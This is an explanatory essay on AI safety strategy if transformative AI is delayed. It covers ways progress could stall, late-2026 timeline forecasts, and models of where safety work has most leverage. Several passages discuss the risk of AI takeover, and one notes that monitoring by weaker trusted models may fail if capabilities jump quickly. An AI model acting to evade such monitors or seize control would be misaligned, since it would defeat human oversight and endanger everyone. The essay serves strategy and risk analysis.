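# AI safety strategy if progress stalls or transformative AI is decades away

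## How AI progress could stall, and how likely that looks in late 2026

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Most people who do this work expect very capable AI within a few years and choose their projects accordingly. But it could take longer if the methods stop improving, investors stop funding development, a war cuts off the supply of chips, or governments deliberately slow development. The right strategy for the field would depend on which of these happens, because each would create different conditions, and on how much weight a long delay deserves.

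### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world on the scale of a new era. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (spring 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives three rough tests for it: the AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend), it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He sets the threshold there because the upheaval is likely to disrupt plans that mature later, so plans need to pay off before then. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. That threshold is lower and less precise, and Ord notes that contributors to *Nature* were already arguing in February 2026 that existing systems meet it.

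A person's *timelines* are their estimate of when AI will reach a specified level, best given as probabilities spread over many years.

A *stall* is a period of years in which AI's general abilities improve much more slowly than before, whatever the cause. A *plateau* is a stall with a technical cause, in which developers add computing power and data but get little improvement. A *downturn* is a sharp fall in investment in AI companies, with or without a plateau. In an *AI winter*, funding for AI and interest in it both collapse after AI fails to deliver what was promised.

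A *paradigm* is the basic method developers use to build the leading AI systems of a period. In 2026, they train large language models to predict text, then improve them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. *Scaling* means improving AI by training it with more computing power and data.

### Four routes to a long delay

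AI progress could reach a **technical plateau**, because the present paradigm may have a ceiling. Developers could run short of good data, or find that each gain costs far more than the last, and have to wait for a new idea that nobody can schedule. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, neither large language models nor the transformer, the design behind them, existed. Paradigms do change within a decade, but nobody knows what the next one will be. The chips and data centres would remain after a plateau, and companies could stay rich for some time by selling the models they have. Public attention would probably fade slowly as successive releases disappointed.

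**Financing could run out** even if the methods still work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, has based this argument on the growth in training costs. The biggest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $3 million to $5 million, and over the next five years the cost of the biggest run rose roughly 300-fold. A second rise of that size would make the biggest run in 2030 about 100,000 times as expensive as the one in 2020, or about $500 billion. Kokotajlo argued that technology companies could not pay that unless AI had by then begun to automate much of the economy. If it had not, he expected progress at least to taper, and he put a good deal of probability on transformative AI arriving far in the future.

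The physical limits take effect at about the same time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that a training run some 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's is feasible by 2030, but that going much further would take more than 40% of US electricity and more chips than factories can realistically make. It also notes that capital spending on AI already approaches $1 trillion a year, and that scaling can continue only if the build-out speeds up. If financing became the limit, companies with large profits from other businesses would keep their chips and staff, while those that depend on outside investment would shrink or sell. Progress would slow to the pace that better algorithms and cheaper chips could sustain.

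**An outside shock** could also stall progress. The usual example is a war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's leading AI chips. Ord lists a Chinese invasion among the things that may have happened by 2035. An invasion would stop the flow of new chips but leave existing ones intact, and those are very unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. Already having chips would matter more than having money to buy them. Governments would have strong reasons to take over the chips they could reach, and the public would be thinking about the war. The US advantage might not last, since Ord suggests that US export controls have pushed China into building its own chip industry.

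**A deliberate slowdown** could happen if governments restricted development or companies agreed to hold back. Unlike other kinds of stall, it would leave money, chips and working methods in place, and public attention would probably be high, since public alarm is the most likely reason for such a decision. Progress could also resume quickly if the decision were reversed. Financial pressure may be part of the motive. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, observes that a coordinated slowdown would ease the laboratories' financial strain, though no public evidence establishes that cost motivated the calls for one. Voter opposition is another obstacle. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 US ballot measures.

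People often confuse a downturn in AI investment with a plateau in AI progress, which leads to bad strategy. In a downturn, investors expect lower profits, whereas a plateau means that more computing power no longer improves AI much. Investors can lose patience while the technology is still improving fast. The laboratories would then carry on with the chips they had already bought, while the public concluded that the danger had passed. Progress can also plateau while revenue is still rising, because businesses take years to put existing models to use. Falling share prices are therefore weak evidence that transformative AI is further away.

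### Where forecasts stand

As of late 2026, the main evidence that transformative AI could arrive early is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic is a leading AI company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over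 the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a doubling in the pace of progress requires a much larger boost to research labour. (She works at METR but took no part in the study.) Overall capability is the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power grows at its old pace, the whole speed-up must come from algorithms, which must then improve two to three times as fast as before. Algorithmic gains in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must rise four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost must keep growing to hold the new pace. Her rough figure for the boost needed today is tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally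 report about twelvefold. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of the trend reaches superintelligence within a year.

Depletion is also the most natural way for the trend to fail. By Cotra's own reasoning, if the boost from AI stopped growing, progress would slow towards its old rate even if researchers kept the same help from AI.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's findings as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4%. Their central milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.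 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Now all six forecasters think it will likely come in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model has a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure. All these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

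Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible readings. In the public numbers, the speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it drops to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the conclusion but concedes that from public models alone one could argue for a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, so the case for acceleration depends on models that outsiders cannot use.

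A more interesting objection concerns METR's 80% figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that this added compute accounts for part of the acceleration. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With the added compute counted, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If he is right, the acceleration depends more on money than METR's figure suggests. On that formula, halving research compute with labour unchanged would cut the rate of software progress by about 27%, so a downturn would slow the laboratories by much less than it cut their budgets.

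Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project have mostly moved in the same direction, though some have moved less far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody acts to slow things down. He also warns against any plan that "fails without a fallback if things take longer". He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's median had been 2032 for AI that learns a white-collar job as a person does. By 19 November the defence press was also covering the shift. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive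 as soon as 2027.

Ord's distribution is much wider. For AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technical progress, he gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance that it arrives in the first five years at about one in five. He argues for a wide distribution because well-informed people persistently disagree, and most of them are very unsure themselves when asked for a full distribution. His best example is Kokotajlo. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but his median was 2030 and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

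Large surveys of researchers are even older, and their forecasts span an even wider range. The ones Ord relies on, by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked thousands of people who had presented at the main AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers became about 30% sooner between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, but the combined forecast still had an 80% interval stretching from years to centuries. Those answers predate the evidence of 2026, so they are little help in judging how strong it is. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years, so forecasters there have been learning quickly, mostly that they had expected AGI too late.

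### Signs that could point to a stall

Growth in chip sales has slowed, but this doesn't look like a limit already reached. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates from data published in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Even flat sales would keep adding to the total stock of computing power. His colleague Luke Emberson estimated earlier, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that this stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing more slowly than that, the stock's growth must eventually slow to match. Hardware also does more per unit of raw computing power than it used to. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while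 raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Forecasts of spending are a better candidate. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that in November the semiconductor analysts SemiAnalysis cut their projection for AI chip spending in 2030 by 40%, to $923 billion. They blamed slower growth in the laboratories' revenue and scarcer debt and equity for data centres, especially for projects without the backing of a large cloud company. They now project $758 billion for 2028, which implies growth of only about 10% a year from then to 2030. The $500 billion training run in Kokotajlo's calculation would equal more than half of the projected world spending on AI chips in 2030. *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*, from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, reports a smaller cut in physical chips, 17% of silicon area, but that is a total for 2026–2030, and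 the forecasts for the near years changed least. These cuts are evidence for a financing limit late in the decade, but they have no bearing on whether the methods still work.

Shares in AI companies fell too in the autumn of 2026. The slower revenue growth and scarcer finance that SemiAnalysis described would be enough to lower expected profits, and share prices with them. If the fall lasts, it is the start of a downturn. It is poor evidence that capabilities have reached a plateau, because in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. Bogaart and colleagues place its score above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

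Only the Stanford AI100 report, an expert assessment of the field produced every five years, addresses the technical question directly. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes the third edition, published on 10 November. The panel of 12, led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, concluded that scaling is running short of new high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. They wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". But they expect progress to continue, driven by smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. They also warned that readers would find the report already out of date.

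Direct measurements so far are evidence against a plateau. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The analysis dates from April, before METR's visit to Anthropic.

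### The chance of ten years or more

Ord gives the most probability to a long delay. His median is 2038, and he puts slightly more than half of his probability after 2036 and a tenth more than a century away. Ord reports that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which implies better than even odds that this milestone is at least ten years away. Both estimates predate METR's.

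Kokotajlo's spring distribution put a 24% probability on dates after January 2037. His figure today must be lower. The range he and his colleagues gave in November leaves 35–65% for all dates from 2028 onwards, and a ten-year delay can account for only part of that.

The November numbers are conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown, but Ord attached no such condition to his. The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a ten-year delay if nobody intervenes, and a 20% chance that governments impose a slowdown lasting that long. Her overall probability of a ten-year delay is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, nearly three times the 10% she would give if she assumed no intervention.

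## The view that the field should work for an early arrival

The effort spent preparing for a scenario should depend on both how likely it is and how much good the work would do if it happened, which people in the field call *leverage*. A forecaster who gives a ten-year delay a 28% chance might therefore spend more or less than 28% of her effort preparing for one. Many people in the field think leverage is highest if transformative AI arrives within a few years. If they are right, the field should mostly plan for an early arrival even if it thinks a long delay is quite possible.

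People used to argue for urgency on nearly opposite grounds. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that those who thought very advanced AI might be only 10 or 20 years off wanted work to start immediately because preparations "could take years or decades". That argument favors starting slow projects early, whereas those who now plan for an early arrival mostly want slow projects to wait.

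### Few people are working on the problem now

The people already in the field will have done most of the work on making transformative AI safe if it arrives in 2027, but only a small share if it arrives in 2045, because governments, companies and many later recruits will have had time to join in. Cotton-Barratt (2015) expressed this as a formula in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, even to within a factor of ten, so he assumed that the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from 100 researchers to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher is worth ten times as much in the smaller field.

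He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, and asked colleagues for rough estimates of three ratios. Their median answers were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present work would fit the early case 1.5 times as well, and that the later case would eventually receive ten times as much work. The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though an early arrival was much less likely. If the last two figures stay the same, work on the early case is worth more whenever an early arrival is more than one-fifteenth as likely as a late one.

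Estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, however, and at 1.4 work on the later case is more valuable. Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which work attracts more work, so that anyone who adds 1% to a field's total leaves it 1% larger from then on. This model compares how much work each case has already received. His colleagues' median answer was that the later case had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable. He built the two models to err in opposite directions, and concluded only that they "weakly suggest" more focus on an early arrival.

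Some of those inputs have changed since 2015. An early arrival looks far more likely now, which strengthens the case. But most people in the field already plan for one, so the field neglects it less than it did. The better argument today is the one Delaney makes in *What timelines to act on*, that the wider world does not take a near-term explosion in AI capabilities very seriously, which gives "an outsized influence" to the few who do.

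*Timelines to what?* applies this reasoning to a career choice. Suppose someone could start work in AI policy in January 2027, or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make her 40% more effective each year until 2036. The essay weights each period by the share of important decisions about AI that will fall within it, using rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and 40% later. With those weights, the degree scores 63 points (1.4 × 45) and starting at once scores 60 (15 + 45). The essay then triples the weight of the years before 2029, on the grounds that help is scarcer then and easier to target. This raises the score for starting at once to 90 (45 + 45), while the degree stays at 63.

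The threefold weight is a crude estimate from survey answers to a slightly different question, and the essay acknowledges that it may be totally wrong. But any weight above 1.2 favours starting at once. The size of the benefit from waiting matters more. If the degree more than doubled her effectiveness, she should take it even with the threefold weight.

### The near future is easier to predict

Plans for an early arrival can also be more specific. Delaney argues that people can foresee fairly well how AGI would be built if it came soon, and so can act more effectively. According to *Timelines to what?*, they probably already know the countries and companies most likely to build it, the general techniques, and the political leaders who would be in charge.

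Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) illustrates how quickly this knowledge becomes outdated. If AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, Forethought expects the developer to be one of today's US front-runners, working under no binding international agreement. If that happens around 2045, it thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead. So someone can write useful emergency procedures for 2027, but would not know which laboratory, country or kind of AI to plan for in 2045.

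Predictability is a good reason to favour the next two or three years over the 2040s, but a much weaker reason to favour 2033 over 2040. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt used "soon" to mean within two decades, and his colleagues were unsure how much that helped. They estimated that work done at the time would fit the early case anywhere from half as well to three times as well as the later one. They were right to be cautious, because the transformer did not yet exist and anyone who aimed research at an early arrival was guessing at the design.

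### Less time means more danger

An early arrival would leave less time for safety research and for governments to prepare. Forethought accepts that this makes an AI takeover more likely, and adds that faster progress could raise the risk further. The most workable defences rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor and help train stronger ones, and if capabilities jump quickly, the trusted models may be too weak to do this. Progress would probably be faster after an early arrival, because AI systems can improve software faster than anyone can build chip factories, and AI is likely to automate the software work first.

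Paul Christiano has long thought that AI is more dangerous if it comes soon. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from well before the current forecasts, he guessed that failure to align AI would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, and more than that if AI came soon. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

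Delaney draws a consequence, which he calls "firefighting", for people who think catastrophe unlikely overall. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to arrival before 2030, with a 25% risk of catastrophe if that happens, and an 80% chance to a later arrival, with a 5% risk. The early case adds 5 percentage points to her total risk and the later case adds 4. If she mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe, she therefore has good reason to work on the early case, even though she thinks it less likely.

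The same reasoning can lead pessimists to the opposite conclusion. Work is valuable where it can change the outcome, and if an early arrival is almost sure to end badly, there may be little anyone can do about it. Delaney observes that someone who thinks the risk is very high might do better to prepare for a late arrival, where success is more feasible. Mowshowitz has some sympathy with the pessimists' premise. He has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and his response is "We need more time." For someone who agrees with him, the most useful work on an early arrival may be to prevent it.

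It is also unclear how much safer a late arrival would be. Today's models learn from human text and pick up a good understanding of human values, which may make them easier to align than whatever replaces them. An early superintelligence would probably come from this paradigm, but a late one might not. Forethought raises this objection but still thinks the risk is probably lower if AI comes later.

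### Slow work can wait, up to a point

Preparing for an early arrival leaves the field time to change course if transformative AI comes late, but the field won't have that time if it prepares for a late arrival and AI comes early. Delaney calls this advantage "option value".

Suppose a field has 1,000 people, and AI will arrive in either 3 years or 13. If everyone works on the early case for the first 3 years and then switches to the later one, the early case gets 3,000 person-years of work and the later case gets 10,000. If half of them work on the later case from the start, the figures are 1,500 and 11,500. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, the doubling from 1,500 to 3,000 is worth about five times as much as the 15% increase from 10,000 to 11,500. Starting with everyone on the early case is therefore better than splitting them evenly if the early case has at least about a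 one in six chance.

Skills carry over as well. Forethought concedes that direct work for an early arrival "builds a research community" that could move on to other problems if AI arrives later. Someone who has spent two years testing models for dangerous behaviour can use that experience on a slower project. Research for a distant date is harder to reuse, because its assumptions about how AI will be built may be wrong.

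But the example assumes that a year of slow work is worth the same whenever people do it. For some technical work, this is about right or even undervalues later work. Safety research that needs a lot of programming should take less effort as AI does more of the programming, so researchers may gain by waiting. Other work takes years, and neither money nor AI can speed it up very much. Forethought objects that not all work for a late arrival "can be costlessly deferred", and its examples are mostly of this slower kind.

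Training a generation of researchers is the clearest example. A student who first hears about AI safety in 2027 may not finish a doctorate until the mid-2030s, and can supervise students only after that. The field's growth also compounds, because each cohort recruits and trains the next. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the field's people and much of its money, has historically grown 10–25% a year. At those rates, a three-year pause in growth would leave the community 25–49% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and that gap would remain until the community began to run out of people to recruit.

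Building a safety community in China would also take a long time, according to Forethought, which thinks such a community matters most if AI comes late, because China's attitude to safety is then more likely to count. The community would need Chinese researchers who are respected in their own institutions, and earning that respect takes time. If funders waited until Chinese laboratories had taken the lead, they would be starting just when they needed the results. Political influence is also slow to build. Forethought notes that candidates for state or junior national office can use those posts to reach more influential ones, but that this takes several elections. Delaney, who leans towards planning for an early arrival, agrees that community building "cannot be speedrun at the end".

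The harm from waiting depends on when AI arrives. If work on a Chinese safety community starts in 2030 instead of 2027, the community loses a sixth of the available time if AI arrives in 2045, and more than a third if it arrives in 2035. In the second case, most students recruited in 2030 will have barely begun their careers. The argument for deferral is therefore weakest if AI is delayed by about a decade, because that is long enough for slow work to produce results but too short to make up for a late start.

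Part of Delaney's answer is to divide the work by person. People at the leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree on the forecast. For the field as a whole, he tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. For the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, that date is before 2028. For Ord, whose distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* has a median of 2038, it is between 2031 and 2038. Someone who shares Ord's forecast could follow this rule and still start several projects that need five years to produce results.

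### Mowshowitz's double test

On 18 November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that humanity could realistically lose control of its future during 2027, though he thinks this unlikely. He therefore thinks a plan that "presumes that it has more time than this" is not a good one. He also thinks a plan that relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 needs a fallback in case they take longer. He argues that small differences in how fast exponential progress accelerates can shift the dates a great deal, and that companies or governments may decide to slow development. He worries that some people have overreacted to the recent evidence and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

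This is too strict a test for single projects. University outreach can do little before the end of 2027, and emergency procedures written for one laboratory in 2027 may be useless in 2040, yet a funder could sensibly pay for both. The test works better when applied to a field's or funder's whole portfolio of projects. Cotton-Barratt made a similar suggestion in 2015, proposing separate efforts for early and late arrivals instead of one strategy for both.

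A portfolio of well-chosen projects can still fail the second half of the test. If funders spend everything by the end of 2027, or staff work at a pace they can't keep up, little will be left to redirect, and the option value that justified deferring slow work will be gone. Work for an early arrival could also make it harder to win attention for a later one. Cotton-Barratt warned that if such work grew too large and conveyed confidence that AI was coming soon, it might "look silly when the threat doesn't materialise on schedule", although he thought it should be possible to guard against this.

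## The view that effort should be spread over many possible dates

Toby Ord thinks the field should treat a wide range of dates as real possibilities from the start, with somebody working on each, rather than only keeping a fallback. He thinks governments and the public still don't take an early arrival seriously enough, but that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond insuring against one and started betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know how the field as a whole divides its work.

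### What follows from disagreement

In his Forethought essay, Ord starts from the lasting disagreement among well-informed forecasters. When two equally competent people disagree, each is closer to the truth about half the time, so a forecaster who gives a narrow range of years must assume that her equals are almost never right when they differ from her. Her equals also come from different fields, and she can't judge everything they know. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of transformative AI within five years and another gives 20%. Someone who trusts them equally should say 50%, and her plans should allow for either of them being right.

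Officials who hear that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive may assume the date that suits them, or wait until the experts agree, by which time only blunt measures will be left. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compares the problem to a town beside a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan, because a year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava. But if it only plans an evacuation and the eruption takes ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

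Ord's argument is weaker when forecasters agree more, and their forecasts have converged since he made it. Several of the distributions he relies on date from 2023, and even his July interview came three months before METR's study of Anthropic. Blending the leading forecasts today would probably give an earlier and narrower range than his.

### Plans that keep their value and plans that lose it

Ord's list of work that produces results only after years includes founding a research field or an organisation, writing a book, doing foundational research, and rising through a government department. In the July interview he added international treaties, alternatives to current alignment methods, and institutions for a world with little work left for humans. If transformative AI arrives late, these projects can be worth far more than quick ones because many of them compound. For example, Ord and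 the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to effective charities, and it now has more than 10,000 members.

Plans that depend on particular companies or politicians lose value quickly. By 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next. By then, a burst bubble may have wiped out today's leading AI companies, and unemployment above 10% may have made voters much keener on regulation. Ord concludes that the field should be more open to policies that could not pass today, spend less time on daily AI news, and be less willing to compromise its values to please the people now running the companies and governments. The right choice can also reverse depending on when AI arrives. He thinks there is no point in starting a European alternative to the American labs if AI is two years away, but that it could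 be the most important project if AI is ten years away.

Shorter forecasts weaken this point. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's spring distribution put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next and 13% on the one after, so a plan that relied on the current administration would probably have missed the crucial period. But in November, Kokotajlo and his colleagues put 35–65% on dates before 2028, a year before the current term ends. For someone near the top of that range, it makes sense to plan around the people now in office.

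### A book that takes five years

Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about AI risk. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have much effect, counting planning, the contract, writing, publication and the time readers take to act on it. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about 20%. Assuming the book is worthless if transformative AI arrives first and keeps its full value otherwise, that risk lowers its expected value by about 20%.

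The same calculation gives very different answers with forecasts from late 2026. The third column of the table compares the book with a project that has its effect immediately. The fourth doubles the value of immediate work because so few people are doing it now. Ord accepts that present work deserves some bonus for this reason, and says this bonus sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

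| Chance of transformative AI within five years | Expected value the book keeps | How many times better the book must be | The same, if immediate work counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 | 10 |

Real forecasters hold views close to each of these. Replying to the forum copy of Ord's Forethought essay, Greenblatt gave about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. A forecaster at the top of the AI Futures Project's range, who gives 65% before 2028, would need to add only 15 points over the following four years to reach 80%. These forecasts use different milestones from Ord's, so the match is rough.

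Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. This is plausible if the slower project loses 20% of its impact. If it loses 80%, even a project four times as good as the alternative is no longer worth it. In July he argued that a loss of 20% or even 50% is easily outweighed if a project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. After an 80% loss, a project with a tenfold advantage is still twice as good as the alternative, but the two are equal if immediate work counts double.

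So the answer depends on how many slow projects are ten times better. Ord's examples are all successes, such as Giving What We Can and the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found about ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. Many projects that looked equally promising at the start will have achieved little, and a founder cannot know in advance whether hers will succeed. The calculation also overstates the book's value, because it counts the full value even if AI arrives in the sixth year, when few people have had time to act on the book.

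On the other hand, forecasts can change much faster than a book can be written, so an author who starts or abandons a book whenever forecasts change will never finish one. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its forecast dates had become only slightly earlier, but by November it had moved them sharply. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and called such guesses unstable.

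### Forethought's model of leverage

The book example covers only whether work finishes in time. In January 2026, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor published a broader model with Forethought. They compared how much good the same effort would do if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. In their 2035 scenario, there may have been a brief AI winter after the current paradigm reached its limits, and businesses and governments have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level.

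The notes to the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, define a scale for the value of the future on which zero is the future after an AI takeover and one is the best future that people could achieve. Expected value is then the chance of avoiding a takeover multiplied by the value of the future if people avoid it. Work can increase expected value by raising the chance of avoiding a takeover or by improving the future that follows, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

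Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% and the future without one is worth 0.2. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.002 (0.01 × 0.2) to the expected value, while raising that future's value by 0.01 adds 0.007 (0.7 × 0.01). Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more at dates when the future would go well without one, and improving the future is worth more when a takeover is less likely.

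To estimate how well the future would go without a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor each multiplied four probabilities. Each probability assumes that everything in the rows above it has gone well. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. The last row is the chance that people think well about their values and reach good bargains with people whose values differ.

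| Taylor's estimate / MacAskill's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

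They concluded that a future without a takeover is worth about 30–50% more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027, and 55–90% more than if it is 2045. A later date gives institutions more warning and more time to learn, which favors 2035 over 2027. By 2045, they expect China and other authoritarian states to have more influence, which they think makes a good outcome less likely. The 90% comes from an arithmetic error, because Taylor listed a product of 0.14 for 2045 but her four numbers multiply to 0.157. With the products recalculated, the 2035 future is worth about 60–75% more than the 2045 one.

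All the inputs are judgments, and some have very little support. Taylor calculated her first row, for 2027, from smaller estimates. She gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does, and China a 10% chance, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it does. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves the 76% shown in the table. She called her numbers in the other three rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill said he was particularly unsure about the last row.

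Those guesses produce most of the result. If 2027 had the same numbers as 2035 in the last two rows, the lead of 2035 over 2027 would shrink to about 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. The order of 2027 and 2045 is even easier to change. In MacAskill's estimates, 2045 overtakes 2027 if the chance of good values in 2045 rises from 13.7% to 14.3%. In Taylor's, it does so if good reflection is as likely in 2045 as in 2035. Her three dates would stay in the same order even if the first row treated a Chinese lead as no more dangerous than an American one. MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that on another day they might have ranked 2027 highest, and say the main lesson is to consider the value of the future at all.

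The model implies that someone who could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario if she could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the subject well and can start now could do this, but they doubt that funders could. If AI arrives in 2027, the field will be short of people rather than money, and funders will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. By 2035, funders could have built organisations and trained staff, and slower progress might give them time to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers under human control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise these researchers to focus on early dates, and funders to focus on dates nearer 2035.

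They tentatively advise people who work on improving the future to plan for about 2045, because a takeover is then less likely to make their work worthless. They don't know whether such people could achieve more or less by then. The field would understand the problems better, but it would probably have less influence over the most advanced AI projects. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies and would find it harder to reach decision-makers in a government project or in China.

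MacAskill and Taylor did not estimate how much risk a researcher or a funder could remove at each date, so their different advice to the two groups rests on argument alone. They also left out the probability of each scenario, which can easily matter more than everything in the table. If a funder thinks the 2027 scenario is three times as likely as the 2035 one, a grant aimed at 2035 must remove at least twice as much takeover risk to be the better choice, even with the most favourable bonus of 50%.

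### Funders who share a list

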